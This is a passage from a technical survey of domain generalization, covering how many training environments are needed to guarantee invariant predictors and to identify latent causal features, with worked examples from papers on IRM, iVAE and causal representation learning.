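A rank computed from the average feature vectors of E environments can be at most E − 1. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) treats languages as environments and extracts the directions that separate these averages, so it must find fewer directions than there are languages. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that eleven languages can give a rank of at most ten. It avoids this limit with a second method that compares translations of the same problem, so each problem contributes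 its own differences.

*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) found that the feature subspaces of 88 languages in the model XLM-R became similar once each language's mean was subtracted, particularly in the middle layers. This suggests that shifts in means account for much of the difference between languages. If so, covariance methods would have smaller differences between languages to use, although variances can still differ within similar subspaces.

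In *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (2020), Piratla and colleagues varied the rank that their speech recognition model reserved for domain-specific effects. Rank one gave the highest accuracy with 50 or 100 training domains. With 200 domains, ranks four and nine tied for the best accuracy, but ranks from one to 24 were all within 0.2 points of each other. They explain that a model can separate out only the domain effects present in its training data, and that a higher rank adds estimation noise. The best rank therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the number of directions in which speech varies.

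*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) comes closest to giving a spectrum. It compares generated images with real ones from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The difference between the two sources dominated the first five components, and variation within the classes dominated the rest. The differences introduced by a single image generator may be simpler than the many differences between two hospitals.

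Scanner data suggest that changing scanners shifts features partly along a few shared directions and partly in more complicated ways. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) used the *SCORPION* regions to measure how far each scanner moved a region's features from their position on a reference scanner. Subtracting a fixed average shift for each scanner reduced the mean distance by 39% for one pretrained network and 21% for another. These corrections use at most four of 384 directions. Most of the distance remained, partly because a scanner's effect depends on the tissue.

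Hou and Huang also fitted a linear correction to paired scans and tested it with and without the test scanner in the training data. For the first network, the correction reduced the distance by 48% when training included that scanner and by 29% when it did not. For the second, the reductions were 18% and 12%. A correction learned from four scanners thus transferred only partly to a fifth, even though every scanner had digitized the same glass slides, so staining and preparation did not differ.

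## Guarantees for most new environments when environments are sampled at random

Guaranteeing that a predictor works in every new environment requires an assumption about which features can change. A weaker guarantee, that it works in most new environments, instead requires the assumption that training and new environments are independent random draws from the same source, such as all the hospitals in a country.

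The promise has two parameters. The first, τ, is the highest error rate allowed within an environment. The second, γ, is the share of environments in which the predictor may exceed that rate. A predictor f keeps the promise if

Pr(error of f in environment e ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − γ,

where e is a random draw from the source. With τ = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, at most one hospital in twenty may see an error rate above 20%. The training environments are random too, so the theorems add a probability δ that the learner draws an unrepresentative set and fails.

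A low average error is a different guarantee, because the error can still be high in many environments. Dwork and colleagues point out that an average of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the environments and only errors in the rest. They also give a case where pooled ERM chooses badly between two classifiers. One has an error of 30% in every environment, while the other has 0% in half of the environments and 50% in the other half. ERM picks the second because its average is lower, at 25%.

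If a single predictor, fixed in advance, fails in more than 5% of environments, the probability that it will pass in all n randomly sampled environments is below 0.95ⁿ. This drops under 5% at n = 59, regardless of the number of spurious dimensions. But a learner chooses among many predictors, so there are more chances for a bad one to pass by luck. With 1,000 candidates, the probability that any bad one passes is at most 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ, and the learner needs 194 environments to bring this bound under 5%. There are infinitely many linear classifiers, so instead of counting them we need a measure of how many behave differently across environments.

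### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues propose a measure called the domain shattering dimension, which is defined for a class of classifiers, a threshold τ and a margin α. The class shatters a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some classifier in the class has an error below τ − α in every environment of the first group and above τ in every environment of the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

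Suppose there are two countries with equal numbers of cow and camel photographs. In the first, 95% of cows stand on pasture and 95% of camels on sand, and in the second the proportions are reversed. The class contains four classifiers, with these error rates:

| Classifier | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the animal's shape | 15% | 15% |
| Pasture means cow | 5% | 95% |
| Sand means cow | 95% | 5% |
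| Always answers "cow" | 50% | 50% |

Let τ be 30% and α be 10 points, so an error below 20% is good and one above 30% is bad. One of the four classifiers is good in both countries, one only in the first, one only in the second, and one in neither. They shatter the pair, so the dimension is 2. If cows and camels in the second country were equally likely to stand on pasture or sand, both background rules would have an error of 50% there. No classifier would then be good in the second country alone, and the dimension would fall to 1.

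The learner in their upper bound picks the classifier whose highest error in any training environment is lowest. Let D be the dimension and n the number of training environments, and suppose some classifier in the class has an error comfortably below τ − α in every environment. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new environments in which the chosen classifier exceeds τ is then at most of order

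(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

The proof extends the calculation for 1,000 candidates. Dwork and colleagues label each classifier in each environment as good, bad or in between. They then use a combinatorial result to show that, on a sample of about n environments, n^(O(D log n)) patterns are enough to cover all the good and bad labels. This number replaces 1,000 in the calculation, and its logarithm gives the term D log² n. The learner therefore needs about D/γ environments, up to constants and logarithms, to reach a failing share of γ.

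Their lower bound, of order (D + log(1/δ))/n, nearly matches the upper bound. It applies to a slightly stricter error threshold and to a family enlarged by a few artificial environments. The enlargement is necessary because the dimension can be large even when the problem is easy. If no two environments share any inputs, one classifier may be the best in all of them, and a learner given the family can output it without seeing any data. The added environments include versions of the shattered ones with reversed labels, so a learner that has not seen an environment can't determine which version it will encounter.

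A class's VC dimension limits how large its domain shattering dimension D can be. The VC dimension, the standard measure of a class's complexity, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers it is the number of features plus one. Dwork and colleagues prove that D is at most of order v log(1/α) for a class of VC dimension v, and they construct classes that reach this bound. Any class that is learnable from examples in one environment is therefore also learnable across environments in this sense. D can also be much smaller than v, and it is 1 if every classifier has nearly the same error in all environments.

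We can bound the dimension more directly in the linear Gaussian model. Suppose environments differ only in their spurious means μ_e. A linear classifier's error then depends on μ_e only through the weighted sum pᵀμ_e, and falls as that sum rises. The error therefore exceeds τ only when μ_e lies on one side of a hyperplane. Hyperplanes in d_s dimensions can divide at most d_s + 1 points in every possible way, so the dimension is at most d_s + 1. This equals IRM's environment complexity, but here the number of environments the learner needs scales with the dimension divided by γ. With 100 spurious dimensions and γ = 5%, that is about 2,000 environments, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

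Random sampling can therefore keep the number of environments needed small only when the shifts are structured. If only three causes shift the spurious means, as in the low-rank counterexample, the weighted sum depends on three numbers and the dimension is at most four. The false invariants are harmless here because new environments come from the same source.

### Approximate invariance under random interventions

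Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2023), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, ask a similar question about invariance instead of error. They ask how many randomly chosen environments a representation must be nearly invariant in before a learner can expect it to be nearly invariant in most others. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of learning from random samples.)

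The learner predicts a target from n other variables, each of which is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise. An environment is an intervention that changes some of these functions but not the target's. A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, and a soft one changes the weights on its causes. The representation selects and scales variables, and a linear regression on top predicts the target. The representation is ε-approximately invariant if, for one set of regression weights, the gradient of the squared error has length at most ε in every environment. IRM's practical penalty uses the squared length of the same gradient.

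Parulekar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every representation that passes this test in all training environments also passes in a share 1 − γ of new ones, given enough random interventions. The sufficient numbers, up to a constant, are:

| Interventions | Training environments |
|---|---|
| Any that leave the target's function alone | (n⁴ + log(1/δ))/γ |
| Hard, on a fixed set of k variables | (k⁴ + log(1/δ))/γ |
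| Soft, on a fixed set of k variables with at most p direct causes each | (p⁴ᵏ + log(1/δ))/γ |

The fourth power comes from counting terms. The gradient is linear in the variables' roughly n² second moments, so its squared length is a sum of about n⁴ products. Checking whether a representation passes is therefore a linear test on about n⁴ quantities, and the VC dimension of such tests is also about n⁴. When hard interventions always set the same k variables, the second moments are quadratic in the k chosen values, so there are about k⁴ terms regardless of the number of other variables.

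With 100 variables, three intervention sites and three causes each, the leading terms are 100 million for arbitrary interventions, 81 for hard ones and 531,441 for soft ones. The soft bound does not depend on the number of variables, n, but it grows exponentially with the number of sites, k, and in this example exceeds the bound for arbitrary interventions at five sites. If the learner observes only linear combinations of the variables, as in the linear Gaussian model, n⁴ becomes n⁸.

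The number of examples per environment depends on n in every case. For m environments and variables no larger than L in absolute value, Parulekar and colleagues give the sufficient number

(4nL²/ε²) · [log(2nm/δ) + n² log(1 + 8n^(3/2)/ε)],

which grows roughly as n³/ε². For ten variables with L = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 environments, this comes to about 3.2 million examples in each. The guarantee for new environments is then 2ε-invariance.

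These guarantees require far more environments than those for ISR-Cov or iterative feature matching, but they don't assume general position or random covariances. They also allow for rare exceptions, which a learner may never see in training, as an example by Parulekar and colleagues shows. The variables form a chain that starts at X₁ = 1 and ends at the target. In each environment, each variable between X₁ and the target copies its predecessor with probability one half and otherwise equals zero. The value of X₁ reaches the target only if all of these variables copy their predecessors, which has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about one in a million for n = 21. In all other environments, X₁ is unrelated to the target, so it looks invariant. A learner would need about 2ⁿ environments to find the exception, but far fewer to guarantee that exceptions are rare.

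Parulekar and colleagues contrast this with a result by Kamath and colleagues, who showed that two random environments are almost surely enough, given unlimited data, if the data distribution is an analytic function of the intervention. An analytic function's behaviour in a small region determines it everywhere, so the rare exception in the chain could not occur.

The guarantee also holds when causal effects happen to cancel. Suppose X₂ is the sum of X₁ and an independent noise term, each with variance 1. Let X₃ be aX₁ + bX₂ plus noise, and let the target be X₂ + X₃ plus noise. A regression of the target on X₁ alone has weight 1 + a + b. If a = −b in every environment, the direct and indirect effects of X₁ on X₃ cancel, so the weight is always 1 and X₁ passes the test. (Parulekar and colleagues name X₂ as the variable that passes, but its weight is 1 + a/2 + b, which still changes with b.)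 Methods that infer the causal graph usually have to assume that such cancellations don't occur, but here they matter only if they fail to hold in a new environment.

Their experiment had seven variables, with interventions on three of them. It used between 3 and 20 training interventions, with 200,000 examples from each. Most sets of variables that were approximately invariant in training remained so in most of 100 new interventions of the same type. The share was lower when the new interventions randomly reversed the signs of the causal weights, which had not happened in training. The experiment measured only stability, which does not imply accuracy, because even a variable unrelated to the target is perfectly stable.

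### Predicting a set of labels

If labels depend on the inputs differently in each environment, there may be no single-label classifier that reaches the target error in most of them. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, therefore let the predictor return a set of labels. They require the set to contain each label in at least 90% of the cases where it is the true one. They minimize the share of environments that miss this target while keeping the sets small.

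Tsibulsky and colleagues first show that linear predictors with two or more features can shatter any number of environments, so the VC dimension, as they define it, is infinite. This is consistent with the finite bound of Dwork and colleagues because Tsibulsky and colleagues use no margin between success and failure. Their definition corresponds to α = 0, where log(1/α) is infinite. A classifier with 89.9% recall fails and one with 90.1% succeeds, so arbitrarily small differences in recall can produce every pattern of success and failure.

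They recover a finite count by restricting the environments instead. Suppose that the inputs with a given label are Gaussian in every environment, with a covariance that varies only by a scale factor. Then, for K labels and d features, of order

K²(d + log(K/δ))/γ²

environments suffice for any linear predictor that meets the target in all of them to miss it in at most a share γ of new ones. For two labels, 105 features and γ = δ = 5%, this is about 174,000 before constants.

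Their practical method, SET-COVER, trains a neural network to return small sets and raises the penalty for each label and training environment where recall is too low. They compare it with robust conformal prediction, which sets a score threshold for each label in each training environment and includes a label if it passes any of these thresholds. The table gives the typical set size and the share of unseen environments that met the 90% target for three data sets from the WILDS collection of real-world shifts.

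| Data (environments) | ERM | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour scans (patients) | 63%, size 1.00 | 93%, size 1.79 | 71%, size 1.05 |
| Satellite images (region and year) | 8%, size 1.00 | 43%, size 1.17 | 72%, size 1.10 |
| Wildlife photographs (camera locations) | 71%, size 1.00 | 86%, size 2.00 | 82%, size 1.01 |

The gain on satellite images is large. On tumour scans, SET-COVER's lead over ERM is smaller than the variation between runs, and the conformal method succeeds mostly by returning both possible answers. Even the better methods missed the target in 7% to 28% of new environments.

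### Minimizing a quantile of the risk

The methods so far fix the error threshold and limit the share of failures. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, fix a share q of environments and look for the predictor with the lowest risk t such that

Pr(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ q.

Setting q = 1 gives the worst case over all environments the source can produce, and q = 0.5 gives the median environment. Eastwood and colleagues' algorithm computes the risk in each training environment, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of these risks and minimizes its q-quantile. The smooth curve extends beyond the highest training risk, and it extends further when the risks vary more, so minimizing a high quantile penalizes variation. As q approaches 1, this penalty dominates and the predictor's risk becomes equal in all environments. For a linear model,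 they give conditions under which the result is the causal predictor.

They also prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the numbers of environments and examples grow. Estimating high quantiles requires many environments. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of the worst 10% of environments for a given predictor, a learner needs 29 random environments, and for the worst 1% it needs 299. With the four to six environments in the usual image benchmarks, the estimated upper tail depends mainly on the choice of smoothing.

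The wildlife photographs are a fairer test, with 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. Training with q = 0.9 reduced the 90th percentile of the test risk from 2.73 under ERM to 1.81, and q = 0.99 reduced the worst risk from 5.25 to 3.55. The average risk also fell, from 1.31 to about 1. On a molecular data set with 44,930 training environments, ERM had the lowest average risk, 0.051. Training with q = 0.99 raised the average only to 0.053 and reduced the worst risk from 16.04 to 7.16.

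On Colored MNIST, the method reached 71.4% accuracy after an initial period of ERM training, compared with 27.9% for ERM alone and 72.1% for a model trained on grey images. Without that initial period, it reached only 53.4%. The probabilistic guarantee cannot explain the method's success, because colour is linked to the label with strengths of 80% and 90% in the two training environments, while the test environment almost reverses the link. The method succeeded because a high q made the risks equal in the two training environments.

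### What random sampling leaves out

Eastwood and colleagues write that a developer could satisfy the premise by choosing 100 American hospitals at random, collecting data from them, and deploying the system in all American hospitals. They concede that independent sampling is rare in practice, because hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that new hospitals could fall outside the original population.

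A moderate change of source weakens the guarantee by a known amount. If no kind of environment is more than c times as common in the new source as in the old one, the predictor fails in at most cγ of the new environments. For example, a 1% failure rate could become 10% in a country where some types of hospital are ten times as common. If the new source produces a kind of environment that the old one never did, no finite c exists, so there is no bound. Even within the old source, an adversary who knows the predictor can make it fail every time by always picking an environment from the failing share.

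A predictor can also meet the guarantee while using a spurious feature. In the earlier linear example, the invariant predictor was 84% accurate in every environment. The classifier that also used the spurious block was 99% accurate with the original spurious mean and 9% accurate with the mean reversed. Suppose 98% of environments have the original mean and 2% have the reversed one. With τ = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, both predictors meet the guarantee. The spurious one has an average error of 2.8%, compared with 16% for the invariant one, so a learner that minimizes average error selects the spurious one even with unlimited data.

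Minimizing the highest training error would reject the spurious classifier, but only if the sample includes a reversed environment. A sample of 50 environments has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none, and the learner then has no reason to give up the spurious classifier, which is more accurate. To exclude it, the user has to set γ below 2% and collect more environments, roughly in proportion to 1/γ. If the source never produces the reversed environment, no choice of γ will exclude it.

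## Nonlinear data: identifying invariant features through exponential-family latent variables

ISR-Mean, ISR-Cov and iterative feature matching all rely on a linear mixing map, which confines the effect of the spurious features to a fixed set of directions in the input. A nonlinear map can spread that effect over every direction. Suppose there is one invariant feature z_c and one spurious feature z_e, and the learner observes

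x₁ = z_c + z_e²,

x₂ = z_e.

The invariant feature is easy to compute from these inputs, because x₁ − x₂² = z_c. If z_c has mean 1 in the positive class, and z_e has variance 1 and means of 0, 1 and 2 in three environments, the positive-class means of the inputs are (2, 0), (3, 1) and (6, 2). These points do not lie on a line, so PCA finds variation in both directions. ISR-Mean therefore has no zero eigenvalue to use, and adding environments cannot produce one.

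A learner could search over nonlinear functions instead, but then many different sets of latent features explain the same data. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with latents that follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, and a flexible mixing map can undo the rotation, so the observed data stay the same. A 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen extends the argument to latents with any distribution. The learner therefore cannot identify the latents from pooled data alone. It also needs an observed variable u, such as the environment's index or the label, that changes the distribution of the latents but not the mixing map.

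### The identifiability theorem

The theorem assumes that the latents belong to an exponential family, a set of distributions whose densities have the form

p(z | u) = Q(z) exp(T(z)·λ(u)) / Z(u).

The functions T(z) are the sufficient statistics, which contain all the information in z about the parameters λ(u). Q is a fixed function, and Z(u) makes the density integrate to one. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the sufficient statistics are z and z², and the parameters are m/s² and −1/(2s²). A new value of u changes only the weights λ(u) on these statistics.

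Khemakhem and colleagues call their method the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE. A variational autoencoder pairs an encoder network, which estimates the latents from an input, with a decoder network, which reconstructs the input from the latents. iVAE assumes n latents that are independent given u, with k sufficient statistics each, and a mixing map that never sends two different latent vectors to the same input. It also allows independent noise in the input, under a mild condition that lets the proof remove the noise.

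Without noise, the log density of an input x is T(z)·λ(u) + log Q(z) − log Z(u), plus a term for how much the mixing map stretches space near x. Subtracting the same expression for a reference value u₀ gives

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = T(z)·(λ(u) − λ(u₀)) + constant.

The stretching term cancels because the mixing map is the same for every u. The left side depends only on the observed distributions, so the right side must be the same for every model that fits the data exactly. For example, if a single latent follows N(0, 1) in one environment and N(1, 1) in another, the right side is z − 1/2. The ratio of the two observed densities therefore determines z at every input, however complicated the mixing map is.

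Each additional value of u gives one equation of this kind, and there are nk unknown statistics. The theorem's variability condition therefore requires nk + 1 distinct values of u whose nk difference vectors λ(u) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that this holds with probability one if the parameters vary randomly and independently, much like general position in the linear case. It fails under structured shifts, such as when the variances of two zero-mean normal latents always rise by the same factor. All the difference vectors then lie on one line, so further environments add no independent equations.

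### The ambiguity that remains

The learner does not know λ, so the equations determine the statistics only up to a linear map:

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

where T̃ and z̃ belong to the fitted model. If every latent has at least two sufficient statistics and the functions are smooth enough, Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the linear map cannot mix different latents. Each fitted latent is then a function of exactly one true latent, although the order and scale remain unknown. For independent normal latents whose means and variances both change, this takes 2n + 1 values of u.

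Normal latents are an exception when only their means change. A rotation of these latents fits the data equally well, so the theorem does not separate them, though it still reduces the nonlinear problem to a linear one.

In simulations with five latents, Khemakhem and colleagues used 40 values of u, each with 1,000 samples and randomly drawn parameters. For five latents, the theorem requires at most 11 values. The average correlation between the true latents and their best-matching estimates was above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants of it failed to recover the latents. The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete inputs, but a later correction withdrew that claim because of an error in the proof. Any map from a continuous latent space to binary data sends different latents to the same input.

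### From latents to a predictor in three steps

iVAE separates the latents but does not reveal which of them are safe to use. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, add this by looking for the direct causes of the label. Their method, invariant causal representation learning, makes four assumptions about the causal graph:

- Every latent depends on the label, the environment or both.
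- The graph has no cycles.
- Given the latents, the input does not depend on the label or the environment.
- Given its direct causes, the label does not depend on the environment.

They also assume that there are no hidden common causes of the variables in the graph.

The first step fits a version of iVAE in which u is the pair (label, environment). The latents can be dependent given u, because two causes of the same label usually become dependent once the label is known. For instance, if a test score is the sum of talent and effort, a high score with little effort implies a lot of talent. Lu and colleagues therefore give the exponential family at least two statistics for each latent, plus neural network outputs that depend on several latents at once. The normalizing constant Z(u) is then too hard to compute, so they fit the exponential family by score matching, which compares gradients of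 log densities and does not need the constant.

The second step uses the same effect to find the label's causes. Lu and colleagues test every pair of latents for dependence, with and without conditioning on the label, and select the pairs that become more dependent with conditioning. A label with only one cause needs a separate procedure.

The third step trains a classifier on the selected latents by ERM. The encoder takes the label as an input, so it can't be used in a new environment, where the label is unknown. The method instead searches for the latents whose decoded output best matches the new input. Lu and colleagues conclude that, with unlimited data, the resulting predictor generalizes optimally to all environments that satisfy the assumptions.

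The second step is weaker than they claim. They state that the dependence between two latents increases only if both are causes of the label, but their assumptions allow counterexamples. Let X₁ be a standard normal cause of the label, and let

Y = X₁ + N,

X₂ = Y − 0.9X₁ + M,

where N and M are independent standard normal noise. X₂ is an effect of the label. Its correlation with X₁ is only 0.07, but this becomes −0.54 once we condition on Y, so the test would select X₂ as a cause. Its link to the label could then change in a new environment.

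### How many labels and environments the theorem needs

In Lu and colleagues' theorem, k is the total number of sufficient statistics (in iVAE it is the number per latent). The theorem requires k + 1 distinct pairs of label and environment whose parameter differences are linearly independent. With n independent normal latents there are 2n statistics, so the count is 2n + 1. If the latents are correlated and every covariance can change, the products z_i z_j become sufficient statistics too. This gives n means and n(n + 1)/2 second moments, so the count rises to

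n(n + 3)/2 + 1.

Here n includes both the invariant and spurious latents. With K labels, each environment supplies K label-environment pairs, so the minimum number of environments is the required number of pairs divided by K, rounded up.

| Latents | Independent: pairs | Environments with 2 labels / 10 labels | Correlated: pairs | Environments with 2 labels / 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 6 / 2 | 21 | 11 / 3 |
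| 10 | 21 | 11 / 3 | 66 | 33 / 7 |
| 50 | 101 | 51 / 11 | 1,326 | 663 / 133 |

Lu and colleagues note that multiple environments are unnecessary if the label alone takes k + 1 suitable values. Their method defines the safe features by their causal role, and its second step tries to infer that role from dependences within the data. This explains the apparent contradiction with the earlier point that one environment contains no evidence about which features are spurious.

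However, having many label values is not enough alone. If each latent is normal given the label, with a mean proportional to the label and a fixed variance, then the parameter vectors all lie on one line, and a continuous label provides no more independent equations than a binary one.

Even with enough pairs, correlated normal latents cannot be separated. Any invertible linear mixture of them is also a set of correlated normal latents, so the data do not determine the original ones. Lu and colleagues' proof excludes this case because it treats the network's outputs as piecewise linear, which makes their second cross derivatives zero, whereas the cross derivative of z_i z_j is 1. A network can approximate this product closely, but then very different sets of latents fit the data almost equally well. For exactly normal latents, an intermediate theorem in their appendix still applies, but it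 leaves a linear ambiguity.

### The invariant features have to shift too

The variability condition applies to every latent, including the features that the linear methods keep. The mean and variance of such a feature depend only on the label, so with two labels its two parameters take only two pairs of values. Its two rows in the matrix of difference vectors are then proportional, and the condition fails no matter how many environments there are. With d_c independent normal features of this kind, the condition requires the label to take at least 2d_c + 1 values.

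Lu and colleagues define invariance differently. Their safe features are causes of the label, and the distribution of these features can change freely as long as the label responds to them in the same way. Lesion size in the earlier hospital example is such a feature if we treat the diagnosis as a response to what the scan shows. ISR-Mean discards lesion size because its class mean shifts, but Lu and colleagues' theorem requires this kind of change.

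In the linear Gaussian model, by contrast, the label generates both blocks of features, so none of the features cause it. A correct search for the label's causes would therefore select no features, even though the invariant ones predict the label well. Lu and colleagues defend their graph by arguing that images and labels are both effects of hidden natural variables. That is plausible when an annotator labels a photograph, but less plausible when the label is a disease that causes the features of a scan.

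### What the experiments show

Their first experiment used two latents and a random neural network that mapped them to ten inputs. The target Y was equal to the first latent, and the second was Y plus noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in the training environments and 100 in the test environment. The mean squared errors were:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.06 | 220.8 |
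| IRM | 0.08 | 149.6 |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 0.29 | 28.2 |
| The same with an ordinary autoencoder | 0.26 | 1,175.0 |

The identifiable model was clearly better than the ordinary autoencoder, and its results varied much less between runs. But all four methods did far worse than always predicting 0, which would have given a test error of 1 because Y has mean 0 and variance 1. With a linear mixing map, ERM and IRM had no measurable test error, while Lu and colleagues' method had an error of 1.01, about the same as always predicting 0. The theorem also doesn't cover this experiment, because the first latent has no density given Y.

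The classification results were stronger. Lu and colleagues ran tests on Colored MNIST and on Colored Fashion MNIST, a similar data set of coloured clothing images. They also used VLCS, training on three of its photograph collections and testing on the fourth.

| Data | ERM | IRM | Lu and colleagues | ERM on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5% | 55.3% | 73.6% | 74.7% |
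| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 81.8% | – |

On the two coloured data sets, their method came within three points of a model given no colour information, and its results varied much less between runs than IRM's. They also changed one latent at a time and decoded the results. Changing a latent the method had classified as a cause altered the digit's shape, while changing one classified as an effect altered only the colour.

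The theorem cannot explain these results, because none of the three data sets has enough pairs. For Colored MNIST, Lu and colleagues used ten latents with 20 individual statistics and 45 network outputs, which requires 66 pairs, but two environments and two labels provide only four. For VLCS they used 50 latents, which requires at least 101 pairs, but five classes and three training collections provide only 15. More environments would not have helped with Colored MNIST, because the label is binary and the distribution of shapes given the label is the same in both training environments. The success may come from the architecture or the training procedure, but it is not evidence that the variability condition holds in practice.

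### Separating the two blocks

Discarding the spurious features does not require separating the invariant ones from each other. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022) use this in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* to reduce the number of environments needed. They divide the latents into a block whose distribution is the same in every environment and a block of d_s latents whose distribution changes. They do not assume an exponential family, but they require smooth, positive densities and latents that are independent of each other within each environment. They prove that 2d_s + 1 sufficiently varied environments identify each changing latent up to order and an invertible transformation. If 4 of 50 latents change, this takes nine environments instead of 101.

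Kong and colleagues want to keep the features that change between environments, and they criticize Lu and colleagues for discarding features that could help predict the label. Kong and colleagues assume that each environment applies its own monotonic transformation to a shared set of underlying features, as when a generic background becomes sand or trees. Their method uses unlabelled data from the target environment to learn that environment's transformation and reverse it. Because it trains on target data, the method does not solve domain generalization as it stands. Without those data, a learner could use only the invariant features.

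The independence assumption also excludes the linear Gaussian model if we pool the classes, because the label affects both blocks and makes them dependent. Applying the theorem to one class at a time removes this dependence. The variability condition would still fail for d_s above one if all the spurious features shared a single variance, as in the original version of that model.

*Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2023) goes further and identifies the changing latents only as a block. This takes n + 1 environments, compared with 2n + 1 for identifying latents one by one. A short argument shows why a block needs fewer. Within one class, let the invariant and spurious blocks be independent, and define

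r_j(z_e) = log p(z_e | environment j) − log p(z_e | environment 1).

This is also the log ratio of the observed densities, because the invariant block has the same density in both environments and cancels. Any other model that fits the data must give the same ratios as functions of its own spurious block, so they stay constant when only its other latent variables change. Suppose that d_s of the ratios have linearly independent gradients at every point. Then z_e cannot change without changing at least one of them, so z_e must be a function of the other model's spurious block alone. Obtaining d_s ratios requires d_s + 1 environments, the same number that ISR-Mean requires for linear data.

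However, finding the spurious block does not isolate the invariant one. Let z₁ and z₂ be two independent standard normal features that never shift, and define

v₁ = z₁ cos z_e − z₂ sin z_e,

v₂ = z₁ sin z_e + z₂ cos z_e.

This rotates the invariant features by an angle equal to z_e. The pair (v₁, v₂) is standard normal whatever the value of z_e, so it looks as invariant as (z₁, z₂). But v₁ is close to z₁ when z_e is near 0 and close to −z₁ when z_e is near π. If the label depends on z₁, a classifier that uses v₁ can therefore reverse its predictions in a new environment. Kong and colleagues also claim to recover the invariant block, but that claim needs a further assumption, because this example meets the conditions of their theorem for the changing latents. Labels can help, because the relationship between v₁ and the label varies across training environments if the distribution of z_e does.

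### Knowing the dimension, reaching the optimum and checking variability

The identifiability theorems assume that the learned model has the same number of latents, n, as the true model, so the user has to know n. Nobody knows n for real images, and Lu and colleagues set it to 10 or 50. A model with too few latents cannot reproduce the data, and one with too many has latents that correspond to nothing in the true model.

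Khemakhem and colleagues prove that iVAE finds the true parameters, up to the stated ambiguity, if the data are unlimited, training maximizes the objective, and the encoder can represent the exact distribution of the latents given the input. In their experiments, the encoder was a normal distribution with independent components, which only approximates that exact distribution for most nonlinear maps. Training is also non-convex, so it may not reach the maximum. The theorems require an exact fit and do not bound the error in the latents when the fit is only close.

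Comparing training runs gives some indication of whether a method consistently learns the same latents. Lu and colleagues trained models on Colored MNIST from different random starting points and found that the learned latents agreed across runs much more closely than those of competing methods. But models with the same architecture can share a bias, so agreement does not prove that they have recovered the true latents.

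The variability condition is the hardest to check because it concerns the parameters of latents that nobody observes. A user can count the available pairs of label and environment, and this count alone shows that the condition fails in all three of Lu and colleagues' image experiments. When there are enough pairs, the user can also examine the fitted parameters, since Khemakhem and colleagues show that if the parameter differences are linearly independent in the true model, they are also linearly independent in an exact fit. This check is weak with finite data, because sampling error makes the estimated differences almost always linearly independent, even if the true ones lie on a single line.

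## Identifying latent causal variables from interventional environments

The exponential-family theorems restrict the distribution of the latents but let the environments differ in almost any way that supplies enough independent equations. Other theorems restrict the environments instead, requiring each to result from an intervention, which changes one part of a causal model and leaves the rest as it was. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* why some restriction is necessary. The learner needs parts of the underlying process to stay the same, so having several environments may not help if their distributions can differ arbitrarily.

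These theorems belong to causal representation learning, which tries to recover both the latent variables behind the data and the causal graph connecting them. An arrow from z₁ to z₂ means that z₁ directly causes z₂. The learner observes only x = f(z), where f is the mixing map. The latents are usually dependent because they can influence one another, so a method that looks for independent latents would return the wrong ones.

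### Kinds of intervention

Each latent variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces it from its direct causes and some noise, such as z₂ = 2z₁ + noise. An intervention replaces this rule. A soft intervention may keep the causes' influence but change its weight, for example from 2 to 3. A perfect intervention removes that influence and draws z₂ from a new distribution. Hard interventions, the kind in Parulekar and colleagues' bounds, fix a variable's value and are also called do-interventions.

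An intervention's targets are the variables whose mechanisms it changes. A single-node intervention has one target, and a multi-node intervention has several. Most of the theorems below do not require the learner to know the targets, which would be hard to name when the variables are latent. But most do assume that each environment has exactly one target and that every latent variable is the target in at least one environment.

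It is a strong assumption that environments differ by perfect single-node interventions. Two hospitals may use different scanners, but they also differ in their patients, staff and record-keeping, so the shift between them changes many mechanisms at once. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) objects that it is unclear how anyone could intervene on a single latent variable before knowing what the latent variables are, and that even an experimenter who could do so may be unable to cut the variable off from its causes, as a perfect intervention requires.

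Controlled experiments come closer, as do simulated environments whose designers can change one setting at a time. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) give the example of a cell exposed to different small molecules. Their assumptions require each molecule to disrupt exactly one cellular mechanism. They do not expect all molecules to be this selective, and suggest keeping only those that are.

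### One intervention per latent in the linear case

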